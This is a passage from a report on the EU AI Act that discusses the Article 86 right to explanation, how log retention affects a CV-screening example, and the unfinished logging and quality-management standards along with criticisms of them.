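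Article 86 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also covers decisions that a person made using the output of an Annex III system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, people who believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

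*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge wrong decisions without an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more sceptical. It welcomes the right to explanation but expects it to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one.

Retention affects this right too. If the applicant asks for an explanation in October, the employer can describe in general how it uses the program, but it no longer has the entry that would have revealed the error by showing that the program credited her with one year of work. She can still send her CV again and ask for a human review, so deleting the log does more harm to people who never complain, because only a look-back could find them.

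The GDPR may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that amendments to the GDPR were still being negotiated when the AI Act's new dates took effect.

### Unfinished standards and complaints about the duties

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into instructions engineers can follow. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

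The main logging standards are the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. Voting on the international draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by 5 June the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and the European one was in public enquiry, but neither was final. DIN, the German standards body, now dates the international standard 2026 and lists its European version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists prEN 18229-1 as still under development.

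A standard for quality management systems, EN 18286, is further along. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The standard could eventually lead providers to check their fixes more systematically than Article 20 requires.

The logging standard would help less with the CV case. According to VDE, the December 2025 draft requires logs to contain error codes, severity, retries, escalation and recovery steps. These fields are useful when a program crashes, but a program that reads "since 2019" as one year reports no error. The draft also requires logs to record human intervention, so there would be an entry if a recruiter overrode a rejection. It prescribes no fixed data structure, so the incompatible formats that Sharif wants to replace with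 his agent log could persist. It reserves long-term storage for logs that the law requires someone to keep, so it is unlikely to extend the six-month retention period.

To try to catch up, the standards bodies are allowing drafts with a positive result in the public enquiry to skip the formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so a company could have to follow a standard with faults reviewers have already pointed out. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee warned the faster procedure could undermine consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, questioned the committee's transparency and the range of its experts, and later complained to the European Ombudsman about how the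 standards are made.

Complaints about the burden helped cause the 2026 delay. In the amendment, the EU acknowledges that compliance has been harder than expected, and blames the late standards and the late creation of national authorities. These reasons mainly concern uncertainty and have little to do with whether keeping logs or checking fixes costs too much. The amendment also lets more small companies use simplified quality management, and replaces the Commission's power to impose a uniform monitoring plan with guidance and a voluntary template. Vendors can adapt a plan to their own organisation, but regulators will find it harder to compare fixes if each vendor measures them differently.

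Other critics think logs usually record too little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, poor oversight or failed attempts to repair a misunderstanding. The cases of the physicians and Waymo's remote assistant support this concern, since investigators needed to know what a person saw and answered. However, Article 12 does not explicitly require such detail for most systems, and a log that contained it would also record how employees work. An employer would have to decide who may read it and make sure that managers don't use it to rank recruiters by speed, since that would encourage recruiters to approve rejections without opening the CVs.
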